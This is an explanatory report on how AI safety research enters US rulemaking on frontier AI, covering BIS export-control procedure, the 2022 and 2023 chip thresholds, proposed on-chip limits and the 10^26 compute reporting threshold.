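# How Technical AI Safety Research Reaches Export-Control and Regulatory Rules on Frontier AI

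## How frontier AI rules are made and where outside research can enter

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2018 governments have written, proposed and sometimes dropped rules about these models and the chips that train them. In the United States much of this work falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls on goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses. Agencies such as BIS often ask the public for comment. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm, respond with technical proposals on how much computing should bring a model under a rule, how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and how to protect it from theft. Whether such a proposal can change a rule depends partly on procedure,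 which determines when officials consider outside views, whether they must reply, and how much of the exchange goes on record.

One filing from 2024 took the simplest route. On 11 September of that year BIS proposed that companies report to it every quarter on very large AI training runs and computing clusters. The notice, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), set 11 October as the last day for comments. On that day the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI and also presses for legislation, sent in five recommendations. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, asked BIS on the institute's behalf to:

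- have companies disclose unforeseen model behaviour within a week of discovery;
- collect the raw data from their safety tests;
- open a confidential channel for their employees;
- register large collections of advanced chips;
- plan for ways of verifying that register.

BIS could then write some of this into a final rule, reject it and explain why, or never issue a final rule, in which case it would not have to answer the institute. AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, has an entry under the same title that still listed the text as a proposal five weeks after the comment period closed.

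### Weights, training and thresholds

The proposal used a few technical terms that recur throughout the rules on frontier AI. A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the network, measures how far the output is from the target and adjusts the weights to bring it closer. BIS's draft definition of training covered both the first long run over a mass of data and later fine-tuning, such as using people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. Anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid to train it, so rules about theft and export tend to focus on the weights.

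Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The BIS draft counts multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, and BIS proposed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For computing clusters, it instead proposed a speed threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, together with a minimum speed for the network between the machines. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take 10<sup>26</sup> / 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the training threshold. Real clusters would take longer because they run below their theoretical maximum.

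Computation appeals to rule-writers because a company can estimate it before a run begins, while the model's abilities become known only afterwards. BIS could therefore ask about runs planned for the next six months. It expected few replies because it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. But computation is only a proxy for ability, and Chaudhry pointed out in the same comment that better algorithms were producing more capable models with less hardware. A fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated, and the executive order behind the proposal directed the Commerce Department to keep it up to date.

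### Notice and comment

US federal agencies ordinarily make rules through notice and comment, a procedure set out in section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, which is part of the *Administrative Procedure Act*. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, naming the legal authority for the rule and giving its wording, its substance or a description of the subjects at issue. Anyone interested may then submit written data, views or arguments, which the agency collects in a docket, the rule's public file. After considering them, the agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Commenters can look for a response in the preamble, the agency's explanation printed before the rule's text. Section 553 also gives any interested person the right to petition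 an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule.

That text does not require agencies to reply to each comment. They reply to many anyway, and not always because a comment persuaded them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) describe Love's argument that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

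The 2024 reporting proposal came under a different regime, which was stricter in one respect. BIS issued it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on the industrial base for national defence. Section 4559 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts rules under that Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, but it requires a public comment period of at least 30 days, which is what BIS gave, and written responses to comments in the final regulation. BIS was therefore legally required to respond in writing to Chaudhry's recommendations, but only if it issued a final rule.

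### Rules that skip the proposal

An interim final rule has legal force without a prior proposal, and comments come afterwards. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued one, effective immediately, that extended licence requirements to foreign companies at least half owned by parties on US restricted lists. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body of US chipmakers, filed its comment a month later, when its members already had to comply. It asked largely for more time, at least 60 more days, because the companies' customer-screening software could not yet trace ownership as the rule required. A prior proposal would have revealed this problem before the rule took effect.

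BIS later suspended the rule, and PolicyRisk's *Commerce Eases Export Rules with Simpler License Exception Reporting*, an automated digest of federal notices, lists 10 January 2027 as the end of the current suspension. An interim final rule is therefore not necessarily permanent. The agency may replace it with a version that responds to the comments, leave it in place for years, or abandon it without responding to them. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Commerce Department announced in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce its interim final rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips and model weights and that it planned to rescind it.

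In a request for information, an agency publishes questions early in the process, usually before it has drafted any text. The answers are not binding, and the agency does not have to reply or issue a rule. The early timing is attractive to researchers because officials don't yet have a draft to defend. The drawback is that a good idea may reappear two years later in a document that doesn't cite the response it came from.

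Draft guidance gives outside researchers a text to respond to. Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or what practices it recommends. Section 553 does not require notice for interpretations or general statements of policy, so an agency that circulates a draft does so by choice unless another statute requires consultation. The final version does not bind companies the way a rule does, but they may still follow it.

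BIS uses an is-informed letter to tell one company that named exports now need a licence. The letter binds the company as soon as it arrives, without publication. The public cannot comment at any stage, so the government has no outside comments to answer. Mondaq (2026) traces the legal basis of the letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 to two provisions, one in the export control statute and one in BIS's regulations on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

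### Why export controls stand apart

Section 553 does not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". The scope of this exception is disputed. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio published a determination that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* (2025) reported that agencies had already been claiming the exception increasingly often. Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin’s Attempt to Redefine a ‘Foreign Affairs Function’*, think courts will probably reject such a broad reading.

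The dispute hardly matters for most of BIS's work, because export controls have their own exemption. Under section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, functions exercised under the Act are not subject to section 553 of title 5 or, with two listed exceptions, to sections 701 to 706, which let people challenge agency decisions in court. BIS may therefore issue a chip rule without proposing it first. If it does take comments, it may ignore them, and the commenter cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to have a judge set the rule aside for that reason. Love explains that agencies answer comments because they want a record that will survive in court, but that reason should carry less weight here than elsewhere. The same section requires advance notice of changes to the export regulations, but only to two committees of Congress.

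The Act does require public comment in one case. Under Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, the government must run a continuing process, with a notice and comment period, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The process must also draw on public information, classified intelligence, reviews of foreign investment and advice from BIS's committees. Under a policy statement elsewhere in the same part of the Code, this work should use expertise from industry and academia as well as government.

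The comment requirement is, on paper, the strongest route for outside research into export control law, but it is weaker than it looks. The section sets no length for the comment period and requires no written responses to comments. The requirement also applies to identifying a technology, while the controls themselves come under a separate paragraph. That paragraph lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls by informing a person that a licence is required, and it is one of the two grounds for the June 2026 letter.

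People inside government have criticised the exemptions for decades. In Recommendation 73-5, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, urged agencies to use notice and comment voluntarily for military and foreign-affairs rules wherever appropriate, and pointed out that this required no new law. In 1991 ACUS went further, calling the exemption in the export control law of the time unnecessary and agreeing with a National Academy of Sciences study that it should be repealed. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018. ACUS itself acknowledged that export control remains a sensitive area and wanted court review to reflect that. One argument for keeping the exemption is that a long comment period gives exporters and their foreign customers months to ship the goods that the rule is meant to stop. This argument is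 strong for a chip that is already on sale, but much weaker for a definition or a reporting form.

In practice, BIS often asks for comments on export rules, before or after they take effect. Mondaq's *Foreign Affairs Assertion May Impact Public Comment Timing for US Trade Rules* (2025) reports that comments on US trade rules have often led to material adjustments, including changed standards, corrected errors and clearer wording. But BIS asks for these comments by choice and can stop doing so. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a drop in the agency's usual public engagement on export controls during 2025 and the first half of 2026, amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

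### The routes in

A written comment is the only route that normally puts the full argument on the public record. Most other routes require an invitation or an appointment.

| Route | Who can use it | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | Anyone, while the docket is open | Yes, the full text, apart from confidential business information |
| BIS technical advisory committee | Members whom the Commerce Department chooses | Partial; the committee on emerging technology reports its findings to Congress each year |
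| Meeting with the White House regulatory review office | Anyone who asks, while the office is reviewing a rule | A log of dates and participants, rarely the arguments |
| Commissioned study | Researchers whom an agency, governor or legislature engages | Only if the sponsor publishes the study |
| Secondment or fellowship | Experts who join a government office for a limited time | Sometimes the appointment, seldom the advice |
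| Appointment as drafter | Experts whom officials name to write the text | Usually the names and the drafts, seldom who wrote which line |

Export control law itself provides for advisory committees as a route for outside research. Section 4817 tasks the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee with identifying technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years. The committee should meet at least every 120 days, and at least half of its members should hold security clearances so that they can see classified material. Congress also exempted it from several sections of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on the openness of such bodies. Members can therefore discuss evidence that commenters will not see, and the public will learn little of what they say. In its 2025 comment, the Semiconductor Industry Association supported reviewing BIS's committees and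 updating their membership, so the chip industry evidently values seats on them.

Outside researchers can raise concerns about a rule through the White House when it counts as a "significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866, which governs central review of regulations. BIS classed its 2024 reporting proposal as significant. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews such rules and hears outside parties during its review. Because the text is nearly complete by then, a meeting is better suited to objecting to one clause than to proposing a new idea.

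Secondment leaves the least evidence of who contributed what. The Defense Production Act lets the president employ "persons of outstanding experience and ability" without pay, generally only as advisers. Someone else presumably pays them, and a reader of the final rule cannot tell which sentences came from them. Drafters are easier to identify, such as the independent experts who led the writing of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

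### What counts as evidence of influence

The best evidence of influence is a stated response, in which the agency says that a comment or study led to a change. BIS gave a clear example in a rule unrelated to AI, *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The agency reported that its first proposal had drawn a single comment, which, together with internal deliberations, had convinced it to start again with a second proposal. Nobody commented on the second, and BIS made it final without substantive change. Even here, an outsider cannot tell how much the comment contributed relative to the internal deliberations.

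Mentioning a comment is not enough to count as a stated response. Tran and colleagues report Love's finding that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments come with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cite a comment in order to reject it. A preamble can also cite research that had no effect on the rule. The 2024 reporting proposal has a footnote to work by Rahman, Owen and You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large AI models. The footnote supports a remark that the threshold then exceeded all or virtually all models in use, which BIS needed to show that small firms had no reason to worry about the rule. The threshold came from the executive order. The footnote therefore proves that somebody at BIS knew the research, but not that the rule would have been different without it.

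Often an agency's stated reasons do not mention a comment, and the next thing to look for is a change between the draft and final rule that matches what the comment requested. This requires both texts, and it cannot show why the agency made the change. For example, BIS's draft reporting rule counted a cluster as large only if the network between its machines ran faster than 300 gigabits per second, while Chaudhry wanted a chip registry that started at 100. If BIS had finished the rule and set the figure at 100, the change would have matched Chaudhry's comment. But the executive order also used 100, so officials could have returned to that figure without reading the comments.

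The rule on half-owned companies is a real example of the same problem. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to stay the rule, and BIS suspended it. But the suspension was also part of a trade truce between the United States and China in autumn 2025, which explains it at least as well. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture, where an industry bends its regulator to its own ends. The same caution applies when the group consists of researchers. A match is stronger evidence of influence if the request was specific and odd (an unusual number, a peculiar definition), if only one commenter made it, and if others with more money asked for the opposite.

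The weakest of the three is the earlier source, where a rule uses an idea that research had already published but there is no proof of how the idea reached the rule. Chaudhry's comment proposed that chips include mechanisms to verify their location and use. If a later rule required location checks, the comment would qualify as an earlier source, but so would the publications cited in its footnotes, and officials may also have heard the idea from a chip company or thought of it themselves. An earlier source does show that the idea was available in time. Dates are more useful for ruling out influence, since a paper that appeared after officials had settled their text cannot have shaped it.

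Sometimes a search finds none of the three kinds of evidence, but research may still have influenced the rule through a fellow working alongside officials or a committee that met in private. The procedure used to make the rule limits what a search can find. Notice and comment leaves a draft, a docket and a final text with its preamble, so all three kinds of evidence are possible. An interim final rule has no public draft, so a match can appear only if BIS later amends the rule. An is-informed letter has no docket or preamble, so unless officials explain their decision, outsiders can find at most an earlier source.

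## 2018 to 2023: chip export controls and the first technical comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began looking for emerging and foundational technologies under the Export Control Reform Act in November 2018, three months after the Act became law. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment issued before an agency drafts a rule. It named 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The second was artificial intelligence and machine learning, with eleven examples covering most of the field, including neural networks, computer vision, speech processing and planning. The last two were AI cloud technologies and AI chipsets. BIS asked how to define an emerging technology, which ones mattered to national security and how controls would affect US leadership. It suggested no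 thresholds or wording for a rule, so commenters had little specific to respond to.

The second notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020), followed in August 2020. BIS wanted "foundational technologies" to cover commodities and software as well as technology, which in export law means the know-how for developing, making or using a product. Chips are commodities, so when the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) asked BIS to consider only technology in this narrow sense, it was in effect asking BIS to leave out finished chips. The association also thought that targeting particular companies and transactions would often work better than controlling a whole industry.

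On 9 November 2020, the last day for comments, Microsoft and the AI laboratory OpenAI sent BIS a joint plan for a "digitally transformed" system of export controls (Microsoft, 2020). They objected that a control on a whole technology blocks its good uses along with the bad. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft and OpenAI propose automating U.S. tech export controls* (2020), Microsoft gave the example of facial recognition, where the same software can find a missing child or a dissident. The two companies wanted enforcement built into products. Software would check who the user was and whether the use was allowed. Sensitive devices would also carry a hardware root of trust, a protected part of a chip that holds secret keys and can prove to other machines that the device is genuine. BSA, a software trade group, made a very similar proposal and pointed out that app stores and payment systems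 already worked this way.

Both proposals came from sellers, for whom self-enforcing products would have kept foreign markets open. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had less of a commercial stake and gave different advice. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* called new controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and most datasets unnecessary and probably counterproductive. It also said that AI chips were not yet a promising target, because if the United States restricted them before restricting chipmaking equipment, the targeted countries would build their own factories and the United States and its allies would lose their control of the supply chain.

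### Two tests in October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first big chip rule, an interim final rule titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out in January 2023 that BIS had disclaimed any use of section 4817, the part of the Act that requires public comment. Yet the association recalled that, in the hearings that led to that section, China-specific controls on semiconductors were generally the first example of why Congress needed it. At least formally, then, BIS made this rule outside the process that had collected the 2018 and 2020 comments.

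BIS consulted its technical advisory committees before publishing the rule. The association understood that the timetable was "highly irregular and compressed", and thought the issues too complex for the committees to handle even with more time. CSET's paper had earlier called for controls on chipmaking equipment, which BIS restricted along with chips. But CSET had wanted the equipment controls to come first, and officials could easily have seen the connection between chips and equipment for themselves, so the overlap is weak evidence that the paper influenced the rule.

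The rule added two entries to the Commerce Control List, the government's list of goods that may need an export licence: 3A090 for certain chips and 4A090 for computers containing them. A chip came under 3A090 only if it met two tests, one for speed and one for interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. For the speed test, the exporter multiplied the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved, and compared the result with 4,800.

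The second test covered bandwidth because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. A fast chip with slow connections spends part of its time waiting. But the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either figure. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lowered the bandwidth in its A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers that kept the A100's arithmetic speed.

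How much the slower links limited a buyer depended on how well its engineers could work around them. BIS evidently concluded that they did not limit buyers enough, because a year later it wrote that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

### Speed and density in October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as another interim final rule. BIS said it made the first rule more effective and less burdensome, and responded to comments. It removed the bandwidth test from 3A090 and introduced two measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is trillions of operations per second times bit length, which is the old speed figure with a clearer method of calculation. The second, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

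Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, the same as a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS used TPP again in its 2025 framework for the worldwide spread of AI chips and in a 2026 limit for data centres.

The 2023 rule has two tiers for data-centre chips. The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Upper-tier chips need a licence, and BIS presumes it will refuse one for China. For lower-tier chips, an exporter can notify BIS before shipping to China and go ahead if the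 agencies raise no objection within 25 days.

Four invented data-centre chips show how this works.

| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | Area in mm² | TPP | Performance density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 800 | 4,960 | 6.2 | Licence |
| 310 | 400 | 2,480 | 6.2 | Licence |
| 310 | 800 | 2,480 | 3.1 | Notification |
| 290 | 800 | 2,320 | 2.9 | Neither |

The first chip needs a licence no matter how slow its links are, which is why the new rule covered the A800. The second chip is half of the first. Its TPP is far below 4,800, but a buyer could match the first chip's computing power by using two, so BIS added the density test to prevent this. The fourth chip is only slightly slower than the third but falls outside the rule entirely, because its TPP is under 2,400 and its density is under 3.2. Nvidia's H20, its later chip for the Chinese market, fell outside the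 rule for the same reason, as it was a large chip with much less arithmetic speed than the A800.

A buyer can still combine two chips of the fourth kind for a total TPP of 4,640, a little less than the first chip's, but they need twice the silicon. The density test therefore makes the workaround more expensive but doesn't prevent it. TPP and density also don't measure how fast a chip reads its memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model rather than training a new one.

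The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the density test in January 2024. BIS had exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 from 3A090 if they were not designed or marketed for data centres. The association took this as an admission that such chips were less powerful, and saw no logical reason why high density should bar a data-centre chip of the same speed from the notification route. BIS had explained in the preamble that many small chips could be combined, and the association's argument does not address this. It is fair to object, though, that the rule treats the same chip differently depending on how its maker markets it.

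The rule also extended the licence requirement to 45 countries, by the association's count, because BIS feared that Chinese firms would obtain chips through third countries or use them in data centres abroad. BIS would approve licences by default for most buyers outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

### What the comments changed

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule that it considered responsive. In the 2023 preamble, it sorted them into 78 topics and answered each one, although it had no duty to do so. The preamble does not name the commenters, but readers can identify some by comparing its summaries with the comments that organisations published themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association's January 2023 filing matches many of the summaries, in places almost word for word.

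The most consequential technical change began when one commenter told BIS that the speed test relied on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry used inconsistently. Others asked for a formula or a manual. In response, BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous, replaced it with TPP and rewrote the technical notes. It is less clear who deserves credit for the change, because the association's filing does not raise the point and BIS says it worked closely on the new note with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee. The commenters identified the problem, but the committee seems to have done much of the work of solving it.

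A second change followed the comments more closely. The 2022 rule had also covered products listed elsewhere on the Commerce Control List if they performed as well as a 3A090 chip. Several commenters objected that companies' compliance systems could not handle a product that was listed under one entry but subject to another entry's restrictions. They suggested either creating new entries or adding a separate paragraph to each existing one. BIS chose the second option and added a ".z" paragraph to nine entries, explaining that it did so in response to the comments. The request was specific and the new text has the form that commenters had suggested, so the change is hard to explain any other way. In January 2024 the association complained that the new paragraphs failed to separate products that needed a licence from those that needed only a notification.

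The industry won very little on procedure. The association asked BIS to return to publishing important rules as proposals first, which it described as long-standing practice until recent years. BIS replied that most of its rules had taken effect without a proposal before the Obama-era export reforms, and that the 2018 Act allowed this. The association also asked for delayed effective dates, and BIS partly agreed, delaying most provisions by 30 days. BIS said a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment.

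The association's broadest complaint was about complexity. It wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the new provisions, that they affected tens of millions of individual items, and that simpler rules would serve BIS better. The preamble attributes these three points to three different commenters. Perhaps other companies had borrowed the association's language, or BIS had split one filing into three. Either way, the number of commenters a preamble cites for a point does not reliably show how many people held it independently. BIS disagreed that hardly anyone could understand the rule but said it was simplifying the text.

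One of BIS's answers does not seem to match the rule, so even its stated responses need to be checked against the rule's text. A commenter asked for a definition of "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the quantity used in the bandwidth test, and BIS replied that it was keeping this parameter in the revised entry. But the revised 3A090, which appears a few pages later in the same document, uses only TPP and performance density. The answer may have been left over from an earlier draft.

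Comments closer to academic research were less successful. One commenter cited research finding that China's military relied mainly on older, domestically made chips, on which US controls would have little effect. BIS conceded this for some weapons but replied that hypersonic missiles and supercomputers for weapons design did need advanced chips. Another commenter argued that as foreign chips pulled ahead, China would face growing pressure to explore every route to frontier AI. BIS acknowledged the comment but changed nothing in response. The type of request probably explains these outcomes more than the quality of the research does. Officials can quickly fix an undefined word that a company reports in a control, but a commenter who questions whether the controls will work at all is asking them to reconsider a policy that the White House has already settled.

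One commenter warned that Chinese users could get around the supercomputer controls by renting machines in other countries, and asked what BIS intended, given its advice in 2009 and 2011 on how export rules applied to cloud services. BIS shared the concern and made it the first of seven new questions for the public. The comment did not change the text of the 2023 rule, but it helped put the subject on the agenda. CSET devoted its comment on the 2023 rule to BIS's question about cloud access. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024) reports that BSA, a software trade group, and the National Foreign Trade Council cited the 2009 and 2011 advice as a reason not to impose any controls on cloud services. If BIS did act, the council and Microsoft preferred restrictions on named entities. By then BIS had proposed that cloud providers verify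 their customers' identities.

### Limits built into the chip

The second of the seven questions came closest to what Microsoft and OpenAI had proposed three years earlier. BIS asked for technical solutions that would stop controlled chips "from being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train large AI models with dangerous capabilities. Chips with such a safeguard could be exempt from 3A090 and 4A090, which would let manufacturers return to the Chinese market with chips that were useful for small and medium-sized AI work but not for the largest training runs.

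In one design BIS sketched, a product would contain a group of AI chips, for example up to 256, that could exchange data with each other at full speed. Communication with anything outside the group could not exceed one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. To keep other chips out of the group, each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key would be stored in a tamper-proof root of trust inside the device, so that the owner could not copy it to an unapproved chip and enlarge the group.

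A rough calculation shows how such a cap would slow training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights across many of these groups. In the usual method, each group calculates how it would adjust the weights, and the groups combine their results before the next step. At two bytes per weight, one full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes, which takes 200 seconds to send at one gigabyte per second. Over 100,000 steps, transmission alone takes 20 million seconds, or about 230 days. Capping one direction is enough, because a group that receives quickly but sends slowly still delays all the others.

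This approach has clear weaknesses. The developer could cut the waiting time by compressing the adjustments, or by letting each group work alone for many steps before exchanging results. The cap also counts chips rather than computing power, so 256 chips of a later generation could do work that once required several groups. And the buyer has the hardware and can spend as long as it likes looking for the keys. BIS was aware of at least some of these problems, since it asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent. It also asked for estimates of how long the proposals would take to reach the market, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy the resulting products.

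In *FLI Response to BIS*, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the question, argued for technical solutions in the governance of AI hardware, and announced a project to improve on-chip governance, in which a chip enforces rules on its owner. It also commented generally on including civil society. The question had therefore reached at least one outside group that was already working on an answer, which was not assured with the open-ended notice of 2018.

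The chip industry was much less receptive. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that such mechanisms would drive foreign customers away from US chips, because those customers would worry about privacy and about the US government monitoring how they used the product. It also thought it highly unlikely that anyone could track semiconductors this way, given that the industry ships over a trillion each year.

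The trillion chips in the second objection include those in toasters and cars, but BIS was asking only about the small share that falls under 3A090. The design in BIS's question also only limits a connection, which it could do without tracking anything or reporting to anyone. The first objection is harder to dismiss. A foreign buyer would have to take the manufacturer's word that the root of trust has no undisclosed functions, and a buyer in China has little reason to do so. The exemption was useful only if customers wanted the restricted product, and the association's members, who stood to profit from the exemption, evidently doubted that customers would.

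The question may have come from the Microsoft and OpenAI filing, which BIS had had since 2020. Both rely on a hardware root of trust and would have the device do part of the enforcing. But security engineers had been using roots of trust for years, and BSA had suggested hardware tools at the same time as the filing. The most distinctive part of the 2023 sketch, a bandwidth limit around a fixed group of chips, is not among the features that Microsoft and VentureBeat described. The preamble does not say who developed that idea in the intervening years.

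In 2024, Chaudhry proposed a different idea to BIS, verifying a chip's location, which can use the same secret key. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the computer measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip look farther away, but never closer. A smuggler would therefore have to extract the key and install it in a machine near the computer, or leave the chip disconnected, which would raise suspicion. The check can establish that a chip is still roughly where the exporter sent it, but not what the owner is computing, so it could not have replaced the bandwidth limit in BIS's question.

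The association's worry about surveillance has more force for location checks than for a bandwidth cap, because a location check requires the chip to send information to someone else. That information could be just a yes or no to whether the chip is within a certain distance, but the customer would still be buying hardware that a foreign government wants location data from.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a further interim final rule on chips in 2024 and took comments on it until 29 April. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access* says the rule addressed questions from industry and other stakeholders. The highlights it lists cover which computers need a notification and which parts for Chinese chipmaking equipment need a licence, but do not include an exemption for chips with built-in limits.

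## 2023 to 2025: the compute threshold and the proposed reporting rule

The chip rules limited which processors a company could ship abroad, but they gave the US government no information about what American companies were training at home. In 2023 several researchers proposed regulating the training run itself. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called for safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and some means of enforcement for models that might threaten public safety. Regulators would need to identify these models before anyone could test them, so the paper covered models that *could* have dangerous abilities and suggested starting with those trained using more than some very large amount of computation.

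Their example of such an amount was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They acknowledged that better data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model, and that their definition was too imprecise to put into a regulation. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so this "outside" research came partly from companies that the rules would cover.

Two months later, on 19 September 2023, Alstott (2023) brought the number to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, which made six recommendations. Alstott worked at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that runs four research centres for the federal government, and had earlier held technology posts at the White House. He wanted companies to protect powerful models from theft during and after training. He thought this duty could start at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, several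 times more than any earlier system had used. He also wanted owners of very large computing clusters, for example those with over 10,000 advanced chips, to report them to the government.

Other researchers proposed a lower threshold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023) would have set it at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were already on sale, while Alstott's threshold would have covered only their successors.

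President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make companies report their large training runs, who held the resulting model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report them.

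Anderljung and colleagues and Alstott are therefore both earlier sources for the number. The exact match is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who wanted a line just above the largest existing models would probably have chosen 10<sup>26</sup>, a round power of ten. Alstott's request for both a training threshold and cluster reports, six weeks before the order required them, is stronger evidence. The details differ, however, because he attached the threshold to security duties, while the order attached it to reporting. And if each of his 10,000 chips performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the speed of the best chips then available, his cluster would have reached only 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, a tenth of the order's figure.

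### RAND and the funded fellows

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* provides better evidence about RAND than these matching numbers. It reports that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a key executive action due from the White House the following week.

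A Politico report went further that December. In a letter to Matheny based on that report, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an account of RAND's role (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico had found that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Alstott had introduced himself to the Senate as a senior information scientist at RAND.

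Cruz also exaggerated in claiming that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessors to review frontier models so that any that proved unsafe could be held back, but the order's reporting provisions only let the government collect test results. Cruz's letter is partisan. He spends much of it accusing the administration of censoring social media, and he treats the order as another attempt to control speech.

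Cruz reports that a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. So RAND accepts that it contributed something to the order. Most commenters cannot show that they contributed to any rule. A spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That can be true even if his staff sent drafts, and Matheny had credited RAND's analyses rather than himself. Nothing public shows whether the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold was in a RAND draft, or whether Alstott took it from Anderljung and colleagues, from former colleagues at the White House or from his own calculations.

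There is less evidence about fellows. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised an earlier Politico investigation of Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had one, and other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Critics saw a conflict of interest, partly because of the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and feared that the fellows would divert attention from more immediate harms.

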